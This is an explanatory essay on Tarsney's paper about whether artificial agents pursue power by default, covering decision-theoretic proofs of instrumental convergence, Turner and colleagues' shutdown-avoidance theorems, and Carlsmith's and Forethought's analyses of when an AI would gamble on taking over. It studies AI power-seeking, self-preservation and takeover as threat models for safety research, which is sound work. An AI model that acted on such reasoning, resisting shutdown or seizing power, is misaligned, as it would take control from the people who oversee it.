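# Tarsney's "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" and weak instrumental convergence

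## Why might AI agents seek power, and what had been proved before Tarsney?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. It matters in AI safety because gaining power may be one of those steps, and a highly capable AI system that sought power might take it from people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) restated the hypothesis in terms of decision theory and proved five propositions about it. The paper was released as a preprint in June 2025 and does not seem to have been published in a journal as of December 2026.

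An agent values a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. A *convergent instrumental goal* is useful for a very wide range of final goals, so someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals might still predict that the agent would pursue it.

### The informal argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the usual starting point, Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-directed AI system would try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, almost whatever its goals were. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the definition that most later authors quote, on which an instrumental value is convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and many situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

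The standard example is an agent that wants only to make paperclips. It cannot make them if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to survive. If someone changed its goal so that it wanted fewer paperclips, it would probably make fewer, so it also has a reason to protect its goal.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said much about power as such. Later authors used "power" as a general term covering survival, resources and information, since all of these add to what an agent can do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". An agent with problematic objectives will therefore generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power.

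The argument that this tendency would lead to catastrophe needs more premises, and Tarsney identifies two. One is that developers could not be very confident, before deploying a new agent, that they had trained the tendency out of it. This premise rests partly on what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An intelligent agent therefore need not care about human welfare or dislike power. The premise also rests on the claim that alignment, giving an AI agent the goals its makers intend, is hard to achieve or at least hard to verify in advance.

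The other premise is that a superhuman agent with an instrumental interest in power would endanger humanity. If it gained power, people might permanently lose control over their future. It might use its power to pursue a disastrous final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips, or harm people along the way to stop them from threatening its position.

Carlsmith's own version has six premises, which also cover whether powerful agents will be feasible by 2070 and whether anyone will have strong incentives to build them. Tarsney examines only the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He does not defend the rest of the argument and is unsure how much weight it deserves, partly because he finds it unclear whether alignment will be hard.

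### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Bostrom's definition combines two claims that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*. One is that power would likely be useful for an agent to have, and the other is that pursuing power would likely be rational for that agent. In Gallow's example, a billion dollars would help with Gallow's ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the wealth, and the attempt might well fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be delayed by stopping to gather resources.

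Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction under the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The argument for catastrophe depends on a prediction about behaviour, which only Goal Pursuit supports.

One reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire power with few drawbacks, so the gap would close. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. This answer is fair against anyone who claims to know nothing about the agent's desires, but it is weaker against someone who claims only that greater ability raises the chance of success, since that is a claim about the world.

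Decision theory offers a way to write such costs and risks down. An *outcome* is a way that things could finally turn out, and a *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *decision tree* lays out the agent's choices and the chance events on the way to each outcome. Here is a version of Gallow's example, with invented probabilities and with utilities in brackets:

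```
start
├─ keep the job ................ quiet life (0.8)
└─ found a company
   ├─ probability 0.9 .......... failure (0.3)
   └─ probability 0.1: success
      ├─ choose to sell ........ rich and free (1.0)
      └─ choose to carry on .... rich and busy (0.7)
```

A *subtree* is the part of a tree that lies ahead after a choice is made. It offers the agent a set of lotteries, one for each strategy the agent could follow from there. After a success, the agent can have "rich and free" for certain, "rich and busy" for certain, or any mixture of the two by choosing at random. An agent that maximises expected utility values a position by the best lottery available there, so success is worth 1.0, which is more than the quiet life. But founding the company is worth only 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so the agent keeps the job. It would found the company only if the probability of success exceeded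 5/7, about 71%. An agent that valued the quiet life at 0.2, with everything else the same, would found the company.

Tarsney works with finite trees of this kind and assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the common argument that optimisation would eliminate agents that don't maximise expected utility because they can fall into sure losses. But the assumption concerns how an agent reasons from ends to means, and leaves open which outcomes it prefers.

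### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

Tarsney considers *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) the closest precedent for his positive results. The paper uses the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. The model consists of a set of states and the actions that lead between them, possibly with an element of chance. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

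A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which the agent collects as reward at every step it spends there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. The optimal value of a state, V\*, is the largest discounted total of reward that the agent can collect from there under any policy.

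Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as, in essence, its optimal value averaged over many reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state with no exit then has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state with no exit, the current state's power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such options, it is 3/4.

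These averages depend on which reward functions one expects. If shutdown were the only state that ever carried a reward, for example, it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most reward functions" in a way that does not depend on a particular distribution. The permutations of a reward function are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour the comparison as strictly oppose it.

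The proofs rely on symmetry. Suppose that swapping the labels of certain states, in pairs, turns every option available at state X into an option available at state Y. Then Y contains a copy of X's options. If a reward function makes X better than Y, making the same swap among the rewards produces a function that makes Y better than X. Each reward function that favors X is therefore matched with a different one that favors Y, so at least as many favor Y as favor X. If Y also offers a further option that would be uniquely best under some reward function, then for at least some lists of rewards, strictly more reward functions favor Y.

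The results that apply most widely concern agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, rewards picked up along the way wash out, and only the states where it can settle make a difference. Consider an agent at a fork. The left branch ends in shutdown, which is permanent. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose between two lasting states, A and B. Three different rewards can fall on the three lasting states in six orders:

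| Rewards, highest first | Best branch | Order after swapping shutdown and A |
|---|---|---|
| shutdown, A, B | left | A, shutdown, B |
| shutdown, B, A | left | A, B, shutdown |
| A, shutdown, B | right | shutdown, A, B |
| A, B, shutdown | right | shutdown, B, A |
| B, shutdown, A | right | B, A, shutdown |
| B, A, shutdown | right | B, shutdown, A |

The right branch is best in four of the six orders. Swapping shutdown and A turns each order that puts shutdown first into one that puts A first. The two orders that put B first turn into each other, and they are the right branch's surplus. With nine lasting alternatives instead of two, shutdown would be best in a tenth of the orders.

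Turner uses a fork of the same shape in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where the agent can eat candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Waiting is best for two thirds of reward functions if the agent cares a lot about the future, but for only half if it cares only about the next step, because candy and waiting are then two states with equal chances of the higher reward. The tendency to keep options open therefore depends on the agent's patience as well as the layout of the environment.

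Turner and colleagues conclude from such results that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one permanent "game over" state, while an agent that stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting patterns of play. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

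Even in this model, the best action doesn't always lead to the state with more power. An appendix to the paper describes a small environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the action that leads to less power is best with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. This is a simple example of Gallow's point about the drawbacks of seeking power, and it shows that "power is valuable on average" and "most agents would choose power" need separate proofs.

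### Why Tarsney wanted something more general

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results are limited, because learned policies are rarely optimal and in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state. They also stated that they had not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then removed some of the restrictions. Their results cover several kinds of decision-making, including choices that an agent learns from experience. All of them are retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, redirects the behaviour.

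Turner has since become much more critical of applying the original theorems to trained systems. In a May 2023 note at the top of the blog post, Turner calls its narrow technical claims correct but the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner thinks it relies on an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Training uses reward to adjust a system's internal workings, and the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. In a footnote to the revised paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes false.

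That criticism does not undermine the mathematics, but it weakens the link to real AI systems. It applies less directly to Tarsney, whose utility functions represent whatever the agent values, however it came to value it. His results still apply to trained systems only if those systems have goals that a utility function can describe.

Tarsney instead objects that the earlier theorems assume the agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards earned at separate times, a form that many goals fit awkwardly. Suppose an agent wants to visit each of three cities exactly once. This goal depends on the whole journey, so rewards for being in a given city can't capture it unless the description of the state also records where the agent has been. A utility function over final outcomes can rank whole journeys directly.

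Tarsney also objects that the theorems assume a lot about the agent's situation. He cites a 2016 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which the agent distributes resources among separate regions of its environment, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources produce more resources. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a proof that holds only for special goals or environments gives it limited support.

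Tarsney also permutes outcomes, but in finite decision trees, where the agent may have any utility function over final outcomes. He aims to state what is right in the informal idea more precisely than Omohundro and Bostrom did, and more generally than the reinforcement-learning theorems do. He also aims to find where the idea stops predicting what agents will choose.

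## In what sense do most goals favour more power?

There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so simple counting cannot define "most goals". Tarsney instead imagines an agent with randomly generated goals and asks how likely it is to choose the option that gives it more power.

### The random agent

The agent's utility function comes from a probability distribution over all the ways of assigning utilities between 0 and 1 to a finite set of at least three outcomes. The distribution represents the ignorance of someone trying to predict the agent. It must meet three conditions:

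- It is *symmetric*. Any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as the same utilities dealt out to the outcomes in a different order. The observer has no reason to think that the agent prefers one outcome to another.
- It is *regular*. The utilities of n outcomes form a point in an n-dimensional cube, and every region of the cube that has any volume has a positive probability. The observer cannot rule out any kind of goal.
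- It is *almost surely non-uniform*. Utility functions that give every outcome the same value have probability zero, because a system that is indifferent to everything has in effect no goals.

A *random agent* maximises expected utility, has a utility function drawn from such a distribution, and chooses at random between options it values equally. The agent is also certain that its utilities will not change and that it will go on maximising expected utility.

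Tarsney's results are meant to hold for every distribution that meets these three conditions. In one such distribution, most agents want a single outcome and hardly distinguish the others. In another, most agents dread a single outcome and again hardly distinguish the others. Gallow assumes in a similar model that learning how much an agent values one outcome reveals nothing about how much it values another, but Tarsney does not.

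A convergent instrumental goal is a ranking of subtrees that predicts which of two a random agent will choose. The ranking is *weakly convergent* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree as the lower-ranked one, *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Weak convergence allows both subtrees to be equally likely, so a weakly convergent ranking may not help predict a particular choice.

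For Tarsney, power is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Grade Tarsney assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries lie inside X's set, with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
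| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after a relabelling of outcomes | weak only |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after a relabelling of outcomes | strict |

### Inclusion and interiority

Suppose that option Y lets an agent have tea or coffee, while option X lets it have tea, coffee or juice. If no agent likes two drinks equally, a third of random agents like juice best, and they choose X. The others can get their favourite either way, so they split evenly between X and Y. A random agent therefore chooses X with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

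The general proof is geometric. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. The lotteries available in a finite decision tree form a solid shape with no dents, because the agent can mix any two strategies by choosing between them at random. If X offers a lottery that lies outside Y's shape, a straight line separates that lottery from the shape. Some utility function increases across this line towards X's lottery, so it ranks that lottery above every lottery Y offers.

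If the extra lottery's expected utility exceeds that of every lottery in Y by at least δ, changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 cannot close the gap. A region of utility functions therefore favours X, and regularity gives that region a positive probability. No agent can strictly prefer Y, since X includes every lottery in Y. Together, these results establish Proposition 1, that inclusion is strictly convergent. It is not absolutely convergent, because some agents may gain nothing from the extra lotteries.

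Under interiority, those agents are no longer indifferent. Suppose Y offers only an equal chance of each of three outcomes, while X offers every lottery that gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.2. An agent that chooses X can raise the probability of its favourite outcome from 1/3 to 0.6. In general, an agent can start with its best lottery in Y and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is still in X's set, so X is strictly better for every agent that prefers some outcome to another. This is Proposition 2, that interiority is absolutely convergent.

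### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that these two relations cover several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery left. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and staying idle, then surviving gives it every option that destruction does, and usually more. But this assumes that an idle agent and a destroyed one lead to the same outcomes, which is false if outcomes are defined to include whether the agent is alive.

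When applied to information, the argument is close to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

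Suppose an agent can win or lose one dollar by betting on a horse that has an even chance of winning, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Before deciding, the agent can hear a free tip, which is favourable half the time. The horse wins with probability 0.7 after a favourable tip and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, betting and not betting are both worth 0 on average. With it, the agent can choose to bet only when the tip is favourable, which is worth 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 dollars on average.

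The agent can also ignore the tip, so listening takes away none of its original lotteries. It adds new ones, such as winning with probability 0.35, losing with probability 0.15 and otherwise not betting. Good's proof expresses the same advantage as an inequality:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

Here f(j,k) is the probability of learning k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given k. On the left side, the agent can choose a different act for each thing it might learn, while on the right side it must choose the same act in every case. The two sides are equal only if one act would be best whatever the agent learned.

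"Free" means without costs in money, time or opportunity, but the theorem has other conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) includes the condition that the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the facts it is uncertain about, and notes that this often fails in games against other agents.

Gallow gives an example in which an agent that wants only paperclips gives some up to stay ignorant. A reliable predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one over, and none otherwise. If the agent learns the prediction, it will see no point in handing over a paperclip, so it expects to end with none. If it first gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, it will hand over one more and expects to end with 9. The example assumes that the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction and cannot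 commit itself in advance. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases because each chance event has a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the agent's strategy.

His trees also assume that the agent knows which branch it has reached. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe an agent looking at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. The agent can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, then 52, 53 and 54 all remain possible, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. The agent then pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. When the number is even, an odd one seems more likely, and the agent loses the opposite bet. It can therefore foresee that it will lose money if it looks. The example depends on a disputed account of what someone learns from an inexact glance, but it shows that Good's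 theorem assumes more than that the information is free.

Resources are Tarsney's main example of interiority. More money, energy or computing power might help an agent pursue any goal, and so widen its set of lotteries in every direction. He admits that this connection is more tenuous because it involves much idealisation.

Taken literally, interiority requires more than any realistic agent could have. Suppose the outcomes include whether a certain volcano erupts this year, which has a 1% probability whatever the agent does. Every lottery available to the agent then gives an eruption that same probability. The set of available lotteries is therefore flat in that direction, like a sheet of paper in a room, and has no interior. However rich the agent becomes, its new position cannot outrank any other by interiority.

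A natural repair is to require room to spare only in the directions that the agent can influence. The richer position then still includes the poorer one and offers more, so by Proposition 1 a random agent is more likely to choose the richer one. But this choice may not be certain, because an agent that cares only about the volcano is indifferent, and some of the permitted distributions give such agents a positive probability.

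### Are these results true by definition?

Gallow warns that power is easily defined in a way that makes its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, having more of it can never be bad. But having more birthday candles can never be bad either if they come without drawbacks, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to collect them. Thorstad makes a related complaint about the theorems of Turner and colleagues. If having power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, it is unsurprising that agents seek it, and an agent might seek it to save the whales.

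Tarsney accepts that his first two proofs are elementary. He points out that his definitions, unlike the one Gallow mocks, do not refer to the agent's own ends. He also replies that the propositions have consequences for what an agent will give up. Suppose an agent can accept position Y, or take a gamble that leads to a bad outcome with probability p and to position X otherwise. Writing u for the agent's expected utility, it prefers the gamble if

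$$p<\frac{u(X)-u(Y)}{u(X)-u(\text{bad outcome})}$$

If X outranks Y by interiority, the numerator of the fraction is positive for every agent that has any preferences, so every such agent will accept some risk to reach X. If X outranks Y only by inclusion, some agents will accept a risk to reach X, but none will accept a risk to reach Y instead.

This answers the objection that the results are empty, but the risk the agent will accept may be very small. If X is worth 0.6, Y is worth 0.5 and the bad outcome is worth 0, the agent will accept a probability of disaster of up to 1/6. If X is worth only 0.51, the limit falls to 1/51, or about 2%. The propositions give no lower bound on how much better X must be, so they do not show that an agent would accept what it usually has to risk or give up to gain power.

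Gallow also notes that power, in the sense of a larger menu of options, is less obviously valuable. More options take longer to consider, and having more than others may cause resentment. In a decision tree, these drawbacks change the outcomes, so the position with more options no longer offers all the lotteries the other does, and inclusion fails. Tarsney agrees that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, hold between a real agent's options, since most choices close something off. He thinks they may still approximately describe some real choices, much as Good's theorem is informative although information is never quite free.

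### Relabelling the outcomes

To compare more situations, Tarsney drops the requirement that X offer the same lotteries as Y. An agent that can choose between tea and coffee seems no more powerful than one that can choose between juice and milk. He therefore counts X as giving at least as much power as Y if some permutation of the outcomes turns all of Y's lotteries into lotteries that X offers.

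This relation is weakly convergent by Proposition 3. The proof pairs each utility function that favours Y with an equally likely one that favours X, much as Turner and colleagues paired reward functions.

Turner and colleagues use only relabellings that swap items in pairs, but Tarsney allows any permutation, and his argument fails for some of them. Suppose Y offers only the lottery (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over three outcomes and X offers only (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Moving every probability one place along turns Y's lottery into X's, so X and Y have equal power under the definition. Suppose also that nearly every agent wants just one outcome, and is equally likely to want any of the three. Agents that want the first outcome choose Y and those that want the second or third choose X, so about two thirds choose X.

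If nearly all agents instead dread a single outcome, Y wins about two thirds of the time, even if X also offers a small region around its lottery and so ranks strictly above Y by permuted interiority. Propositions 3 and 4 are therefore false as stated, but both hold if relabellings may only swap outcomes in pairs. Under this restriction, however, comparisons are no longer transitive. Swapping the first two outcomes and then the first and third also turns Y's lottery into X's, but the resulting contest can be uneven even though each swap alone gives an even one.

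Even with simple swaps, permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent. Tarsney's example has two options over three outcomes:

```
start
├─ up ............ (1/2, 1/3, 1/6)
└─ down
   ├─ choose ..... (1/3, 1/2, 1/6)
   └─ or choose .. (1/6, 2/3, 1/6)
```

Going up offers one lottery, and going down offers two. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so only the first two matter to the choice. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome and down if it prefers the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because only agents that would have gone down anyway would choose it.

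Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy of Y to lie strictly inside X's set, not on its boundary. Suppose option A offers every lottery that gives the first outcome a probability of at least 0.7 and each of the other two at least 0.1. Option B offers only (0.13, 0.74, 0.13). Swapping the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into (0.74, 0.13, 0.13), which lies strictly inside A's set.

Random agents split evenly between B and its relabelled copy. Any agent that prefers the copy to B also prefers A to B, because A contains the copy. Some agents that slightly prefer B to the copy also choose A, because it offers an option they value more than B. More than half of random agents therefore choose A. For example, an agent with utilities (0.98, 1, 0) values B at about 0.867 and the copy at about 0.855, but it can get 0.886 from A by choosing (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

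The general proof finds such agents by gradually changing a utility function that favours B into one that favours the copy. At some point B and the copy are equally good, and the room to spare makes A better than both. A is still better just before that point, where the agent slightly prefers B to the copy. Regularity gives the utility functions near that point a positive probability, so permuted interiority is strictly convergent, as Proposition 4 states.

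It is not absolutely convergent. An agent that wants only the second outcome can get it with probability 0.74 from B but at most 0.2 from A, and regularity gives agents close to this one a positive probability. Tarsney's own example compares a choice between two certain outcomes with an even lottery over two others. His conclusion is correct, but the example does not fit because the first option's lotteries form a line segment, which has no interior by his definition.

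The advantage can also be slight. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, a random agent chooses A over B about 53% of the time. Tarsney notes that some relations less demanding than permuted interiority are also strictly convergent, but he proves (Proposition 5) that no such relation can rank every pair of decision trees.

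## When does the result predict what an agent will do?

The four relations between sets of lotteries leave many pairs of situations unranked, and they don't predict which of two unranked situations an agent will choose. Tarsney therefore asks whether another measure of power could rank every pair. His Proposition 5 shows that any ranking that covers all decision trees fails to be even weakly convergent if the observer knows no more about the agent's goals than the three conditions on a random agent allow.

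### Why no ranking covers every choice

The proof needs only one awkward pair of options. With three outcomes, the pair looks like this:

- Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/2 on each of the other two.
- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 on each of the other two.

None of the four relations ranks A against B. Option B can give an outcome a probability of 3/5 and A cannot, but only A can rule an outcome out. Relabelling the outcomes makes no difference, because each option is symmetric across the three outcomes.

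An agent's choices stay the same if its utilities are rescaled so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Let m be the value of the outcome in the middle. The agent does best under A by removing its worst outcome, and under B by raising its best:

$$u(A)=\frac{1+m}{2},\qquad u(B)=\frac{3+m}{5}$$

Option A is better exactly when m is greater than 1/3.

| Agent | m | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
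|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | near 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| On the boundary | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | either |
| Easy to please | near 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best one. Such an agent mainly wants protection against the few bad outcomes. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants the power to make its few favourites more likely.

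The option a random agent will probably choose depends on how common each type is. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, m is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses A two times in three.

The answer is very different under other permitted distributions. Suppose that 99% of agents find two outcomes perfect and the third worthless, with each outcome equally likely to be the worthless one, and that the other 1% have independent utilities as before. A random agent then chooses A about 99.7% of the time. If the 99% instead find one outcome perfect and the other two worthless, a random agent chooses A about 0.7% of the time. A complete ranking must place A at least as high as B or B at least as high as A, and either way one of these two populations contradicts it.

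The same construction works for any larger number of outcomes. With ten, A removes one outcome and leaves a probability of 1/9 on each of the other nine, while B raises one outcome to 1/4 and leaves 1/12 on each of the others. An agent that wants only one outcome is more than twice as likely to get it with B, but an agent that only wants to avoid one outcome still prefers A.

Tarsney mentions one complete measure that matches the ordinary idea of power fairly well. For every event, meaning every set of outcomes, take the highest probability that the agent could give it, and then average these numbers. Three outcomes form eight events:

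| Event | How many | Highest probability under A | Highest probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One particular outcome | 3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Either of two outcomes | 3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.6875** | **0.65** |

By this measure, A gives more power than B. Agents with independent utilities do tend to choose A, but nearly every agent in the hard-to-please population chooses B.

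The kind of power an agent wants also depends on how its utilities are distributed. If most outcomes have similar utilities and a few are outliers, the agent mainly wants power over whether the outliers happen. If half the outcomes have utilities near 0 and half near 1, it wants to be sure of getting one near 1, and being able to pick the very best outcome adds little.

An observer who knew the distribution could calculate which of any two options a random agent is more likely to choose. Even then, it may be impossible to give each option a single power score that matches every comparison. For example, let P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) be the two one-lottery positions compared earlier. When nearly every agent wants just one outcome, Q beats P by about two to one. By the same reasoning, a third position, R = (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), beats Q but loses to P, so the three comparisons form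 a cycle.

### Gambling on absolute power

Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can guarantee its favourite outcome, so no other position is worth more to it, whatever its preferences. Another position is worth as much only if it also guarantees the agent one of its favourite outcomes.

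Tarsney accepts that absolute power is an idealisation and may be impossible. In a grand-world decision, for instance, different acts can never lead to the same outcome, so an agent that has seized power can no longer bring about an outcome in which it never seized it.

An attempt to gain absolute power may also fail, so the earlier limit on the risk an agent will accept applies here too. Let the agent's best outcome be worth 1, the status quo q and a failed attempt f, with f lower than q. In terms of the chance of success p, the agent makes the attempt when

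$$p>\frac{q-f}{1-f}$$

Suppose an agent expects little from the status quo, with q = 0.3, and failure would leave it only slightly worse off, with f = 0.2. It will try for absolute power if its chance of success is above (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5%. An agent that already has most of what it wants, with q = 0.9, and would lose everything by failing, with f = 0, will try only if its chance of success is above 90%.

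How easily an agent is pleased therefore still matters, because it affects the value of the status quo. Suppose the status quo gives each of three outcomes an equal chance, and failure brings about whichever outcome the agent likes least. The value of the status quo is then q = (1 + m)/3, and the value of failure is f = 0. The chance of success an agent needs before it will gamble ranges from about 1/3 for the hardest agents to please to about 2/3 for the easiest. With independent utilities, as before, no random agent gambles when the chance of success is 1/3, half do at 1/2, and all do at 2/3.

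Tarsney leaves calculations of this kind to future research. He thinks the most interesting case is an agent that has a limited chance of success and for which failure would be very bad. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But the percentages above come from an assumed distribution of utilities, and he says the hard part is finding a well-motivated distribution for such an agent.

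In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith analyses the same choice and admits leaving instrumental convergence too vague in earlier work. The essay lists four things that affect the choice besides the chance of success. *Satisfaction* is how much the agent likes its best alternative to seeking power, and *failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power. The condition above does not include inhibition.

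Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values keeping her job at 0.4, getting caught at 0 and having the money at 1. If she has no scruples, stealing is worthwhile only if her chance of success is above 40%, so she steals. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success to 0.7, the threshold rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, and she stays honest.

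These considerations matter much less when power is easy to get. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature assumes a superintelligent AI that could take over the world with little risk and by many routes. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do. The argument then requires only "very weak forms" of instrumental convergence, because the AI only has to value having taken over more than its best alternative. Tarsney's condition gives a similar result, since an agent with p close to 1 will refuse the gamble only if the status quo is already worth nearly as much as its best outcome.

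Carlsmith also requires the AI to plan, and to care about consequences far enough in the future that it has time to use the power it gains. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into more computers, but may not have time.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to change the other side of the comparison by paying AI systems to cooperate. Consider an AI that wants paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, with nothing left if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Now suppose that its utility from wealth of w dollars is

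$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and no amount of wealth is worth more than 1, so the attempt at takeover is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, it prefers an offer of x dollars to attempting takeover when 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, so an offer of about $394 is enough.

This AI is easy to please in Tarsney's sense, because a few hundred dollars gives it nearly everything it could want from wealth. But no payment will work unless the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover. Forethought concedes that an AI powerful enough to be almost certain of success would not meet this condition, and hopes to make deals with less powerful systems first.

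### Is nearly absolute power nearly as attractive?

Since absolute power may be out of reach, Tarsney extends the argument to *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. He reasons that small changes in the available lotteries only slightly change a position's expected utility for a given agent and the probability that a random agent chooses it. He is right about expected utility, but a calculation with three outcomes shows that the claim about probability is not always true.

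Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent can guarantee either the first or the second without seeking power. Absolute power would let it guarantee any of the three. Near-absolute power would let it give any one outcome a probability of 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. Assume that no agent likes two outcomes equally.

The choice between absolute power and the alternative has the same form as the earlier choice between three drinks and two, so a random agent chooses absolute power with probability 2/3. This figure includes indifferent agents that pick it by chance.

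If near-absolute power replaces absolute power, the two thirds of agents that like the first or second outcome best are no longer indifferent. The alternative is worth 1 to them and near-absolute power at most 0.99, so they choose the alternative. Agents that like the third outcome best choose near-absolute power, except for a few that like their second choice almost as much. With independent utilities, the probability of choosing near-absolute power is 33.0%.

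Replacing 0.98 with 0.999 or 0.999999 moves this probability toward 1/3, not 2/3. The jump occurs because absolute power leaves most of these agents exactly indifferent, while even the smallest imperfection makes them prefer the alternative. They prefer it only slightly, since they would lose at most 0.02 by choosing near-absolute power. So near-absolute power is nearly as valuable as Tarsney says, even though a random agent is only half as likely to choose it.

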